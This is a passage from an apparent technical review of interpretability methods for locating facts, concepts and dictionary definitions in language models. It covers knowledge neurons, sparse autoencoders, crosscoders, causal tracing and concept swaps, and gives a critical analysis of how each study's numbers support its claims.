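Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, and P is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron has a given value. The formula adds up the changes in P as the neuron's activation rises from zero to w̄. As written, it equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability of "Dublin" would fall if the experimenter switched off that neuron alone. Like other tests of one part at a time, it can miss neurons that compensate for each other.

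For each sentence, they kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum. They then kept only those shared by most rewordings of the fact, to exclude neurons that respond to grammar or particular words. Of nearly 37,000 neurons, this left an average of 4.13 per fact, mostly in the top layers. However, they had adjusted the required share of rewordings until the average fell between two and five, so the count of about four is largely a product of the procedure.

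Intervening on the neurons gives better evidence. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation lowered it by only 1.5%. But after a 29% fall, an answer with a probability of 0.90 would still have a probability of 0.64 and remain the model's most probable answer.

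The neurons are also not fully specific to one fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those", in the same top layers as the neurons for facts. Zeroing the plural neuron made other plural words such as "several" less likely, along with "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together and do not store knowledge. Zeroing them changed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases.

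Finding two to five influential neurons is weak evidence that a model stores facts in a special way, because the same search finds about as many for the grammatical difference between "this" and "these". The Dublin neurons may still have something to do with Dublin. Neither study tested dictionary definitions.

### Attention heads

Attention heads are larger units than neurons, and a model has far fewer of them. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) start with a vector for the concept, such as the average hidden state over texts that express it. They run the model on about 100 such texts, measure the cosine similarity between this vector and what each head adds to the residual stream, and keep the heads with the highest average similarity. Google's small model Gemma-2-2B-IT has 26 layers of eight heads, or 208 in all. For each of "dog", "San Francisco", "yelling"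 and the French language, five heads scored clearly higher than the rest. Across all the concepts and models they examined, the number of such heads was between 3 and 10. The five heads for French were all in the later layers.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so a head that adds a tiny vector exactly in the concept's direction ranks above one that adds a large vector roughly in that direction. The method also leaves out the MLP sublayers, which may contribute more to the concept than all the heads together. It therefore shows that few heads write something closely aligned with the concept, but not that few parts of the model produce it.

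### Limiting a probe to a few neurons

Probes can also measure how few neurons are enough to read out a concept. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained linear probes on at most *k* neurons of a layer, varying *k* from 256 down to 1. It tested over 100 features, such as whether a text is in French, on seven models from the Pythia family. Plotting accuracy against *k* provides the evidence needed to claim that a concept is localised.

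Choosing the neurons is hard because a layer with 3,072 neurons has nearly five billion possible groups of three. When *k*, the number of neurons in the group, is small, an algorithm can provably find the best group among a preselected set of promising neurons. For larger *k*, the method is to train a probe, keep the neurons with the largest weights, retrain the probe on those, and repeat.

Researchers found superposition in the early layers of a real language model. The phrase "social security" means something that neither word means alone, and three neurons in one layer responded to the pair but mostly not to either word in other pairs. Each neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases, some of them more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. For example, if "social security" drove each neuron to 2, the sum would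 be 6, while an unrelated phrase that drove one neuron to 4 and left the others at 0 would reach only 4.

Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to respond to one thing only, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, zeroing the French neuron raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8%. In the largest, with about 524,000, it raised the error by 0.2%. So one neuron can be enough to *detect* French in a model that hardly depends on it. (The number of neurons needed to read out a feature also changes with model size, in different ways for different features.)

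A probe may need several neurons because its concept combines properties that each have their own neuron, so needing several doesn't prove superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for whether a person is alive, for gender and for particular sports, so a probe for living female footballers would need three. The same may be true of definitions. If "edge" needed two neurons, one might represent boundaries and the other surfaces, and the concept would be distributed only in the sense that it has parts.

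The choice of probe can also determine whether a concept appears localised or distributed. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, distinguish focused neurons, which learn a concept individually, from group neurons, which represent it in combination. They point out that different penalties on a probe's weights favour one or the other. Suppose two neurons always fire identically. A probe predicts equally well with a weight of 1 on one of them or 0.5 on each. A penalty on the squares of the weights is 1 for the single weight and 0.5 for the pair, so training spreads the weight over both neurons. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights is 1 either way, and if one neuron fires slightly more strongly, training puts all the weight on it. The concept then appears distributed under the first penalty and localised under the second, although the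 model is the same. Limiting the probe to *k* neurons has a similar bias towards localisation, because adding a duplicate of a neuron it already uses doesn't improve its predictions.

### Where concept neurons gather during training

Most studies examine finished models, but in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) followed the neurons for 200 word senses from WordNet, such as "earthquake", through the training of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 24 layers. For each sense, they collected sentences that contain it and 1,000 that don't, and translated them into the other languages under study. They then ranked the MLP neurons by how well each one's activation separated the two groups, and recorded which layers contained the top 500.

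| Stage of training | Where the top 500 neurons were |
|---|---|
| Before training | Mostly in the first layer |
| Step 1,000 | Even more concentrated in the first layer |
| Step 100,000 and later | Many in the first layers, fewest at layer 10, then two peaks in later layers and few in the last |

An untrained network can tell the sentences apart only by the words they contain, so the first layer's dominance early in training is little evidence of how the model encodes meaning. Comparing languages helps separate words from meanings. By the end of training, any two languages shared about a sixth of their top 500 neurons, far more than expected by chance, and the shared neurons were mainly in layers 10 to 17. The first layers still held many of the top neurons, but these differed between languages. The larger BLOOM-7B1 showed the same trends.

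The researchers also set the 500 neurons found with Spanish sentences to their typical values for a concept and had the model generate text from an empty prompt. At training step 10,000, it mostly wrote in Spanish about the concept. At step 400,000, setting the earthquake neurons still produced text about earthquakes, but mostly in English. These neurons therefore influence meaning separately from language, at least as a group. Since the researchers chose the number 500, the experiment is better evidence of where in the model the concepts lie than of how few neurons each one needs.

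### Sparse autoencoders

If a concept lies along a direction across many neurons, a better unit than the neuron would be the direction itself. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to find such directions without labels. It takes a hidden state *x*, turns it into a long list *z* of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds *x* from them:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

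x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function *f* sets most entries to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ Σ|z_i|, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second encourages the use of few features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. If training succeeds, a single feature may represent a concept that was spread over 1,000 neurons.

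Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used ready-made autoencoders for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer. They gave the model prompts about the capitals, currencies and languages of countries, translations of words, and changes to verbs. At each layer they kept the five most active features at every token. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. Removing features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text left separate groups of linked features, or modules. Some corresponded to a concept such as China and others to a relation such as "capital city".

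Eight of the ten country modules began in the first layer, as did all the word modules. The modules for China and "love" spanned nearly all the layers, while those for Nigeria and "red" stayed in the early to middle ones. Most relation modules occupied only the last quarter to half of the model. The modules for changes to verbs extended into earlier layers, though they too were denser in the later ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model represents concrete things early and abstract relations later. Bogdan's probes also found relations in later layers than object properties. But a relation such as "capital city" also determines what kind of word the answer must be, and a model prepares its output in the later layers. That could explain the pattern without reference to abstractness.

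To test the modules, they switched off the one for China, amplified the one for Nigeria, and checked whether a question about China now got the answer for Nigeria. They compared whole modules with the single feature whose removal changed the output most. On the questions about countries, the success rates were:

| What they swapped | Single feature | Whole module |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 83% | 96% |
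| The relation | 83% | 93% |
| Both | 75% | 90% |

They take the gap as evidence that concepts are distributed over populations of features. But one feature already achieves 83%, and all the others together add 13 percentage points, which by most standards would count as localised. Swapping one verb for another worked only 48% of the time, and the researchers had to choose by hand which modules stood for which concept.

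### Features that span several layers

A module that spans 20 layers might contain 20 stages in processing a concept, or a single signal that the residual stream carries through those layers and that each layer's autoencoder learns separately. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) notes that training one autoencoder per layer often yields such redundant features.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic. A crosscoder reads the hidden states of many layers at once and rebuilds all of them from a single list of features. Each feature has its own direction at each layer, so it can follow a signal whose direction changes from layer to layer. Separate autoencoders for each layer would count a signal that persists from layer 3 to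 layer 20 as 18 features, while a crosscoder would count it as one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes crosscoders as useful for removing these duplicates and for showing which features persist unchanged and which ones later layers modify.

In practice, ordinary crosscoders do this badly. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained them on eight layers of each of four small models and measured how evenly each feature depended on the layers:

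coherence = (sum of the dependence on each layer) / (largest dependence on any layer)

Coherence is 1 if a feature depends on only one layer, and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. It was above 7 when measured by the size of the feature's direction at each layer. It was only about 2 when the researchers blanked out one layer of the crosscoder's input at a time and measured how much the feature's activation changed. The typical feature therefore helped to rebuild all eight layers but took its information from about two.

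They then changed the design so that features drew on common patterns across layers, and randomly hid layers during training to discourage reliance on any one layer. This roughly doubled the second kind of coherence. Features that depended on many layers tended to detect concepts, such as US states or words for negative feelings, while those that depended on one or two mostly detected digits and punctuation. The spread across layers is partly a result of the training, which rewards features that can be read from many layers. Blanking out a layer also changes what the crosscoder receives, but not what the language model does. The experiment therefore shows that information about these concepts is available across many layers, but it can't show that many layers work to produce it.

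### Do the features belong to the model?

All these counts assume that the learned features are the ones the language model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data for which they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder to learn the same number of features. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts are in real text, all four autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were the most common ones. An autoencoder may therefore have no feature for a rare word, even if the language model represents it along a single direction.

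For real hidden states, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared normal autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some of the weights at random values or kept them close to random values:

| Test | Constrained versions | Normal autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Can another model describe what activates a feature? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Can a single feature identify a known concept? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
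| Can features change one attribute of a thing and not others? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

When there are over 70,000 features, almost any concept will match some of them by chance, so finding a "China feature" is weak evidence that the model has one.

However, the directions were not entirely random in the version that did best on the last test. Training could move each one as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction moved this far can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature at right angles to the starting point, whereas two random directions in a model of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score on the last test fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. They describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of autoencoders.

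Korznikov and colleagues also cite earlier findings that an autoencoder's features depend on the training settings and the random starting values. If two autoencoders trained on the same model divide "China" into different numbers of features, neither number is a property of the model alone. The co-activating modules need the same kind of control, because replacing one country with another is close to what the constrained autoencoders could do. Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders.

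## Restoring a definition after corrupting it

Researchers can find out which layers a model relies on by damaging its input and seeing which internal states, when restored, repair the answer. Causal tracing, the best-known method of this kind, is a form of activation patching that damages the input with random noise. Researchers developed it to study facts and later applied it to dictionary definitions.

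### Causal tracing step by step

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method to find out where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They ran each prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, they saved every hidden state and the output of every sublayer.
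2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject (here the Space Needle) before the first layer. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, which made the right answer much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they kept the noisy input but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer. The model then computed everything after that point as usual.

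They repeated the third run for every token and layer, and calculated two differences in the probability *P* of the right answer:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of about 18.5 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states in the last layers on the last token of the prompt also had strong effects, which Meng and colleagues call unsurprising. The new discovery was the earlier site, in the middle layers and well before the answer, where restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

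"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that the middle MLP sublayers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name, and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the last token. The paper tests this by restoring a hidden state while holding the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of it. The model therefore seems to need the middle MLPs to get from low-layer information about the Space Needle to "Seattle". This is stronger evidence than the basic trace because it shows what the restored state's effect depends on.

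The pattern has exceptions. For a question about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name. Niu and colleagues recalculated the average effects and found the pattern less stable than Meng and colleagues had reported. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in all four models tested, with MLPs dominant at the early site and attention at the late one.

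### Ten layers at a time

When Meng and colleagues restored the output of a single MLP sublayer, the effect was generally negligible. They inferred that the decisive information accumulates over several layers, and so they restored ten neighbouring MLP outputs at once. A window centred on layer 17, for example, covers layers 13 to 22. The 6.6 points are the effect of such a window. (A single hidden state can have a large effect because it includes everything the earlier layers added.)

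The best-known evidence that models localise facts therefore also suggests that no single layer's MLP does much to recall them. This is consistent with the position of Meng and colleagues, who conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact, and so localise facts only to a range of layers.

Windows also make it harder to tell how many layers matter. In three invented cases, the layers that matter are centred on or near layer 15, and the windows cover ten layers as above:

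| What it takes to restore the word | Windows that restore it fully |
|---|---|
| Layer 15 alone | The ten centred on layers 10 to 19 |
| Layers 12 to 19, all of them together | The three centred on layers 14 to 16 |
| Layers 11 to 20, each adding a tenth | Only the one centred on layer 15 |

A single decisive layer produces a broad plateau, while a group of layers that must work together produces a narrow peak. A reader who takes the narrow peak as a sign of localisation therefore misreads both cases. In the third case, the windows centred on layers 6 to 24 would all restore at least part of the word, so the plot would have a sharp peak with long slopes. Real plots are noisy and mix many prompts, so these shapes are hard to tell apart.

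Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much restoring a window of layers together inflates their apparent effect. They first restored the MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL one layer at a time, which produced only a weak peak. They then added up the effects of neighbouring layers and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. Restoring them together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for windows of five and 1.59 times for windows of ten.

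They suggest that a restored window may keep corrupted information from flowing through those layers, or that the layers may together do something none of them can do alone. Measuring the effect in probabilities can also make it larger than the sum of the layers' separate effects. For example, three layers might each add 1 to the logit of "Seattle" when restored, starting from a probability of 5%. Restoring one layer would raise the probability by about 7.5 percentage points, but restoring all three would raise it by about 46, twice the sum of the separate effects, even though the layers do not interact.

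The result also depends on the type of corruption. Zhang and Nanda replaced the noise with a different subject, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". Restoring windows of five MLP outputs gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a barely visible one with the swapped subject. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times lower with the swapped subject than with noise.

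They suspect that noise disrupts the model's workings as well as removing information, because such inputs never appeared in training. Their evidence comes from running GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Some attention heads copy the right name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence, and in clean runs they gave it 0.58 of their attention on average. Adding noise to the second "John" made them split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Swapping the names preserved the heads' normal behaviour, with the names' roles reversed.

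Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that results from noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic problems the swap gave the sharper peak. The two methods also test slightly different things. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so swapping them preserves anything the model uses only to identify those shared features, while noise removes it. Some of the difference between the peaks could therefore be real.

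Even the finding that the last token of the subject matters most depends partly on the measure. With swapped subjects, the effects at that token added up to 4.33 times those at the middle tokens of the subject when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

### Tracing dictionary definitions

Aljaafari and colleagues appear to be the first to apply causal tracing to dictionary definitions. They selected 8,348 WordNet definitions of at most 25 words, each with a single-token answer. They fine-tuned the 28-layer GPT-J-6B on 80% of them and kept the rest for testing. Their prompt put the definition first, as in "the boundary of a surface is often referred to as:".

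They traced only test definitions that the model answered correctly, and report results for 818 of them. They added noise to the definition, then restored one hidden state, ten MLP outputs or ten attention outputs. For each definition, they listed the ten combinations of token and layer with the largest effects, and counted where these fell. In the table, the layers are numbered from 0, and the prompt means the words after the definition:

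| What they restored | Share of the top ten by layer | Share on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ten MLP outputs | Layers 17, 18 and 19: 15%, 17% and 16%; layers 0, 3 and 4: about 12% each | About 70% |
| Ten attention outputs | Layers 16, 17 and 18: 22%, 20% and 19% | About 98% |
| One hidden state | Layer 21 and above: over 85% | 99% |

The important MLP states cluster in the early and upper layers, the important attention states in the middle-upper layers, and the important hidden states in the top layers. This pattern held for both nouns and verbs, and definition length made no clear difference.

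Aljaafari and colleagues interpret the two MLP clusters as two stages, in which early layers pick out words closely tied to the answer, such as "boundary" for "edge", and later layers combine words when no single word points to the answer directly. In individual traces, the important states moved towards the end of the prompt when the definition contained no closely tied word. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the definition the model uses for "edge". "Boundary" is nearly a synonym, so the model could get from it to "edge" while making little use of the surface.

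The early cluster is harder to interpret than the upper one. If the windows are placed as in Meng and colleagues' procedure, those centred on layers 0, 3 and 4 all start at layer 0, the lowest layer. The first MLP alone could then account for the entire cluster. Zhang and Nanda note that in GPT-2 this MLP strongly affects the output whatever the task, although GPT-J may differ. Restoring the first layers at a word such as "boundary" also nearly restores the word itself, because the corruption was applied at the input. Any recovery would then show that the output depends on the word, but not that those layers encode the concept of an edge.

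The position of the early cluster also depends on how Aljaafari and colleagues combine the traces. In the median trace, 70% of the top ten states were in layers 15 to 22 and the rest in layers 6 and 7. In the mean trace, 80% were in layers 17 to 21 and the rest in layers 13 and 14. The upper cluster stays in roughly the same layers, so it is the more reliable of the two. To combine definitions of different lengths, the researchers padded the shorter traces with zeros, so one position in the average can represent quite different kinds of words.

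For attention, the important states are much easier to locate in the text than in the layers. The last token accounted for about 99% of the top ten states and 78% of the top fifty. The model must produce the answer at this token, so the attention sublayers are probably gathering information from the definition there. Aljaafari and colleagues call the attention layers distributed, partly because their important states cover a wider range of layers than those of the MLPs. But if a single layer were decisive, the ten neighbouring windows that include it would also succeed, and they could fill the top-ten list. In GPT-J, one window covers more than a third of the model. Tracing single layers and separate heads would help to show whether attention is distributed, and Aljaafari and colleagues recommend studying the heads.

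They also compared the parts of a definition. Among the ten most important MLP states, the broader class ("boundary") accounted for just over 8%, and distinguishing qualities for just over 11%. Among the top fifty, the figures were 6% and 31%. Definitions often have one word for the class and several for the distinguishing qualities, so the class probably matters more per word than these percentages suggest, at least among the strongest states.

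Aljaafari and colleagues repeated the experiment in Spanish with BERTIN GPT-J-6B. The hidden states and attention outputs showed much the same pattern as in English. Important MLP states covered a slightly broader range of layers, with the earlier layers more prominent, especially near the end of the definition. The researchers infer that the mechanism does not depend on the language. However, BERTIN is a version of GPT-J trained further on Spanish text, so it may have inherited the pattern from GPT-J. Some of the Spanish definitions were also machine translations from English. A separately trained Spanish model would provide a stronger test.

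All these traces come from models fine-tuned on thousands of reverse-dictionary examples. The fine-tuning could have strengthened some routes from definition to word or created new ones, so traces from GPT-J without fine-tuning might be different.

### Why restoring the output always works

Bahador (2025), in *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, draws a sharper contrast, concluding that definitions are localised while associations between facts are distributed. Bahador fine-tuned GPT-2 on 9,958 abstracts of medical papers dealing with epilepsy, then patched activations from a run with a right answer into a run with a wrong one. The measure was the logit difference between the words of the two answers, and the proper formula for recovery is:

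recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each published result concerns one question. The association question asked what certain electrical discharges in the brain are associated with, and the definition question asked what the abbreviation for those discharges means. The last column applies the formula to Bahador's own figures:

| Question | Restored part | Corrupted | Restored | Clean | Reported recovery | Recovery by the formula |
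|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | First feed-forward layer | −0.34 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 56% | 70% |
| Definition | Final output layer | 0.97 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 100% | 100% |
| Association | "Convolutional" layer | −1.46 | −0.09 | 0.13 | 13.6% | 86% |

Bahador reads the 56% as a sign that the association is spread over several layers, and the 100% as a sign that the output layer holds the definition. But the model computes its logits only from the final output, so replacing that output with the one from the clean run makes the restored logits identical to the clean logits. The top and bottom of the formula are then equal, and recovery is 100%.

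This would happen if the first layer held the definition, if all the layers shared it, or if the network had random weights and had learned nothing. It would also happen with the association question, which Bahador did not test at the output layer. The comparison between 56% and 100% is therefore a comparison between an early part of the model and its output, and says nothing about whether definitions and associations differ. (Bahador describes the patch as replacing the *weights* of the output layer, but both runs use the same weights, so replacing them would have changed nothing. The reported recovery makes sense only if the patch replaced the layer's output.)

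The other two results also have problems. The 13.6% is the share of the difference that the patch did *not* recover, so this layer had a large effect. GPT-2 also has no convolutional layers in the usual sense. The layer described as convolutional turns 768 numbers into 3,072, as the first half of an MLP sublayer does, so the first and third results probably concern the same kind of component.

More fundamentally, the inputs already contained the answers. The input was the question followed by the right answer in the clean run, and by the wrong answer in the corrupted run. Bahador measured how strongly the model predicted the words of each answer as the *next* word. A model that tends to repeat recent text could do well on this measure without encoding anything about epilepsy, and patching could simply carry over the words of the answer. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence about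 where GPT-2 stores definitions or associations.

The hidden-state results in the definition study have a milder form of the same problem. On the last token, the states just below the output come close to determining the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that causal tracing is a test of what a state represents based almost entirely on how the model uses it. The concentration of hidden-state effects in the top layers is therefore to be expected no matter where GPT-J stores its definitions. The attention and MLP results are more informative because the restored outputs contain only what those sublayers add.

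### Does each category have its own layers?

If a model stores related concepts together, facts about crows should depend on mostly the same layers as facts about other birds, and on different layers from facts about brakes. Burger, Hu and Le tested this in *Beyond Individual Facts* (2024) with about 122,000 facts, most of them written by GPT-3.5, in 34 categories. Two series of categories followed biological classification, from the American crow or the domestic dog up to all organisms with complex cells. The others covered the organ systems of the human body and the systems of a car.

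They traced the facts that three sizes of GPT-2 completed correctly. GPT-2 XL completed between 20% and 23% of the facts correctly. For each category, they ranked the layers by the effect of restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject. They compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed.

In GPT-2 XL, the average correlation was 0.82 among the bird categories, 0.76 among the dog categories, 0.66 among the car systems and 0.56 among the organ systems. The correlation between birds and dogs was 0.79, but between birds and organ systems it was 0.55. Birds and dogs each had a correlation of 0.11 with the mixed facts that Meng and colleagues used. Burger and colleagues take this as evidence of a broad kind of locality, in which related categories give similar profiles across the whole model.

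However, they found no separate layer for each category. The effect was strongest at layer 5 for the American crow, layer 4 for its genus, layer 16 for the crow family, layer 5 for the order containing that family, and layer 15 for birds in general. Overlapping windows can't explain these jumps, since ten-layer windows centred on layers 5 and 16 share no layers. But the effects were small, mostly under 10 percentage points, and the confidence intervals were very wide. If a category has two peaks of similar height, a slight change in the facts could move the maximum from one to the other.

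The case for broad locality is also weaker in the smaller models. In GPT-2 Medium, all pairs of topics had correlations between 0.88 and 0.91, so birds resembled car systems about as closely as they resembled dogs. In GPT-2 Large, the dog categories correlated with one another at only 0.34, although dogs and birds as a whole correlated at 0.76.

The low correlations with the mixed facts may be due more to how the facts are written than to their subject matter. The mixed facts are mostly about particular people, places and companies, whereas GPT-3.5 wrote short general statements on all four of the new topics. In one of the examples Burger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 to imitate, the traced model must complete "The first bronchi to branch from the trachea are the right and left main" with "bronchi", a word already in the prompt. For facts like this, the trace could show where the model copies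 a word rather than where it stores knowledge of the lungs.

### Rewording the question

If a trace shows where a model holds a concept, it should give the same place when the question changes its wording but not its meaning. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, tried this with a few facts in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
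| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |

Results for other facts were similar, tending to fall in the same region of the model without identifying a single layer. Benz and colleagues conclude that causal tracing may be unsuitable for locating a fact in a single layer. This would be a problem for methods that edit one layer at a time, though whether the traced layer is the best one to edit is a separate question.

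They chose these examples by hand to demonstrate a software tool, and say that firm conclusions would need a larger study. The movement is also compatible with a stable location. If each number is the centre of a ten-layer window, the three Eiffel Tower windows cover layers 8 to 17, 12 to 21 and 16 to 25. All three include layers 16 and 17, so these layers could play the same role each time while other parts of the prompt shift the peak. Single-layer traces could rule this out, if their effects were large enough to measure.

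A prompt can also suggest the answer by itself. In both Space Needle prompts above, "Seattle" was already among the ten most likely next words when Benz and colleagues converted the hidden states at layers 2 and 3 into predictions. They think the word "downtown" caused this, because "Seattle" no longer appeared so early when they moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence. The traced layer for that version was still 14.

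In a similar test, Aljaafari and colleagues traced the roughly 42% of their reworded definitions that GPT-J answered correctly. Attention outputs showed consistent patterns across the rewordings, and hidden states responded to similar words, such as "isolated", "solitary" and "without company", wherever they appeared in the definition. MLP outputs also showed a similar overall pattern, but the same concept appeared at different locations. The researchers see this as a sign of distributed encoding, but it could also arise because the MLPs process whichever words the definition contains, and different words have different effects. Leaving out the definitions that the model got wrong probably makes the traces look more alike than they would for rewordings in general.

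A larger change in the question can make a model use an entirely different route. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured in two ways which year a model treats as current. It asked the model directly, and it used prompts such as "In 1960 there" to find the first year for which the model rates "is" or "will" as more likely than "was". After instruction training, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data.

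In OLMo2-7B, an open model, the researchers could change the tense in the verb test by intervening on a single direction at the last token of the year, at any layer from 4 to 22. They found no consistent causal pathway for the direct question. The verb test supplies a year and requires a verb, while the direct question requires the year itself, so the model need not use the same representation for both. But a researcher who had traced only the verb test could easily have concluded that the model holds the current year in one well-defined place.

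## Swapping one concept for another

In a concept swap, a form of activation patching, the experimenter copies the hidden state of one word into a prompt about another and checks whether the answer changes to fit the new word. For example, if the state for "turmeric" is copied into a question about the colour of a cherry, the model should answer "yellow". Unlike causal tracing, a concept swap adds no noise to the input. It is a more demanding test than repairing a damaged prompt, because the copied state has to work in a sentence it did not come from.

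### Turmeric in place of a cherry

In *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) used swaps to test whether models store narrow concepts (hyponyms), such as salad, at different depths from broader ones (hypernyms), such as dish. They sampled nouns for animals, food and trees from WordNet, and had the language model Grok-3 arrange them into hierarchies and write prompts about them. One person checked the results and corrected fewer than 4% of the answers. This gave 892 source prompts covering 241 concepts in 30 groups, each containing a broader concept and the concepts directly below it.

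For turmeric, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric" and save the hidden state at "turmeric" after every layer.
2. Run it on "The color of a cherry is" and record the logit of "yellow".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the state at "cherry" after one layer with the state for "turmeric" after the same layer. Record the logit of "yellow" again.

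The effect of that layer is the second logit minus the first. They repeated the third step for every layer. When the source noun had several tokens, they averaged the saved states.

In this example the source prompt contains the word "yellow", so attention could have copied the answer into the state for "turmeric". The source prompt for "bagel" does not mention its colour, so the problem doesn't affect every item. The measure also tracks only the logit for "yellow", so a patch that made every colour word more likely would count as a success, even if "red" gained just as much. Swapping in a noun for something neither red nor yellow would show how much "yellow" rises merely because "cherry" was removed.

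To give each noun a single depth, they adapted the centre of gravity, the weighted average of layer numbers that Tenney and colleagues had used for probes. They took the five layers with the largest effects and weighted them with softmax, the formula that also turns logits into probabilities:

weight of layer *i* = e^(effect of *i*) / (sum of e^(effect) over the five layers)

The depth of a concept is the average over the nouns grouped under it. The table shows how often the narrower concept had a lower centre of gravity than the broader one above it:

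| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 71% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 67% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 73% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 50% | 63% | 69% |

Twelve of the 18 figures lie between 61% and 78%, the range that Almeida and colleagues give as typical. A test that accounts for the size of the differences in depth was significant in 16 cases, and one that only counts which concept came first was significant in 14. Almeida and colleagues conclude that models tend to store narrower concepts before broader ones, though how strongly depends on the model and the category.

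These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. The tree category has 45 pairs but only six broader concepts, so each appears in seven or eight pairs on average. If one broader concept gets an unusual depth, all its pairs are likely to give the same result. The tests treat the pairs as independent, so their p-values are probably too small.

The trend was strongly reversed for trees in Llama-2-7B, where the narrower concept came first in only 10 of the 45 pairs. Almeida and colleagues suggest that this is because the tree hierarchy is unusually flat, but in Gemma-2-9B the narrower concept came first in 89% of pairs from the same hierarchy.

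They offer several reasons why a narrower concept might come later. The first is that a concept may be stored in several layers, which would make the centre of gravity unreliable. The two concepts may also be almost equally broad, the model may treat them as unrelated, or they may appear in different contexts in its training text. Word frequency may matter too. In 6 of the 12 combinations of model and category they could check, the order was associated with how common the words are.

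### What the centre of gravity leaves out

Suppose that patching layers 2, 3, 4, 24 and 25 has equal effects and patching any other layer has none. Each of the five gets a weight of 0.2, so the centre of gravity is

(2 + 3 + 4 + 24 + 25) / 5 = 11.6

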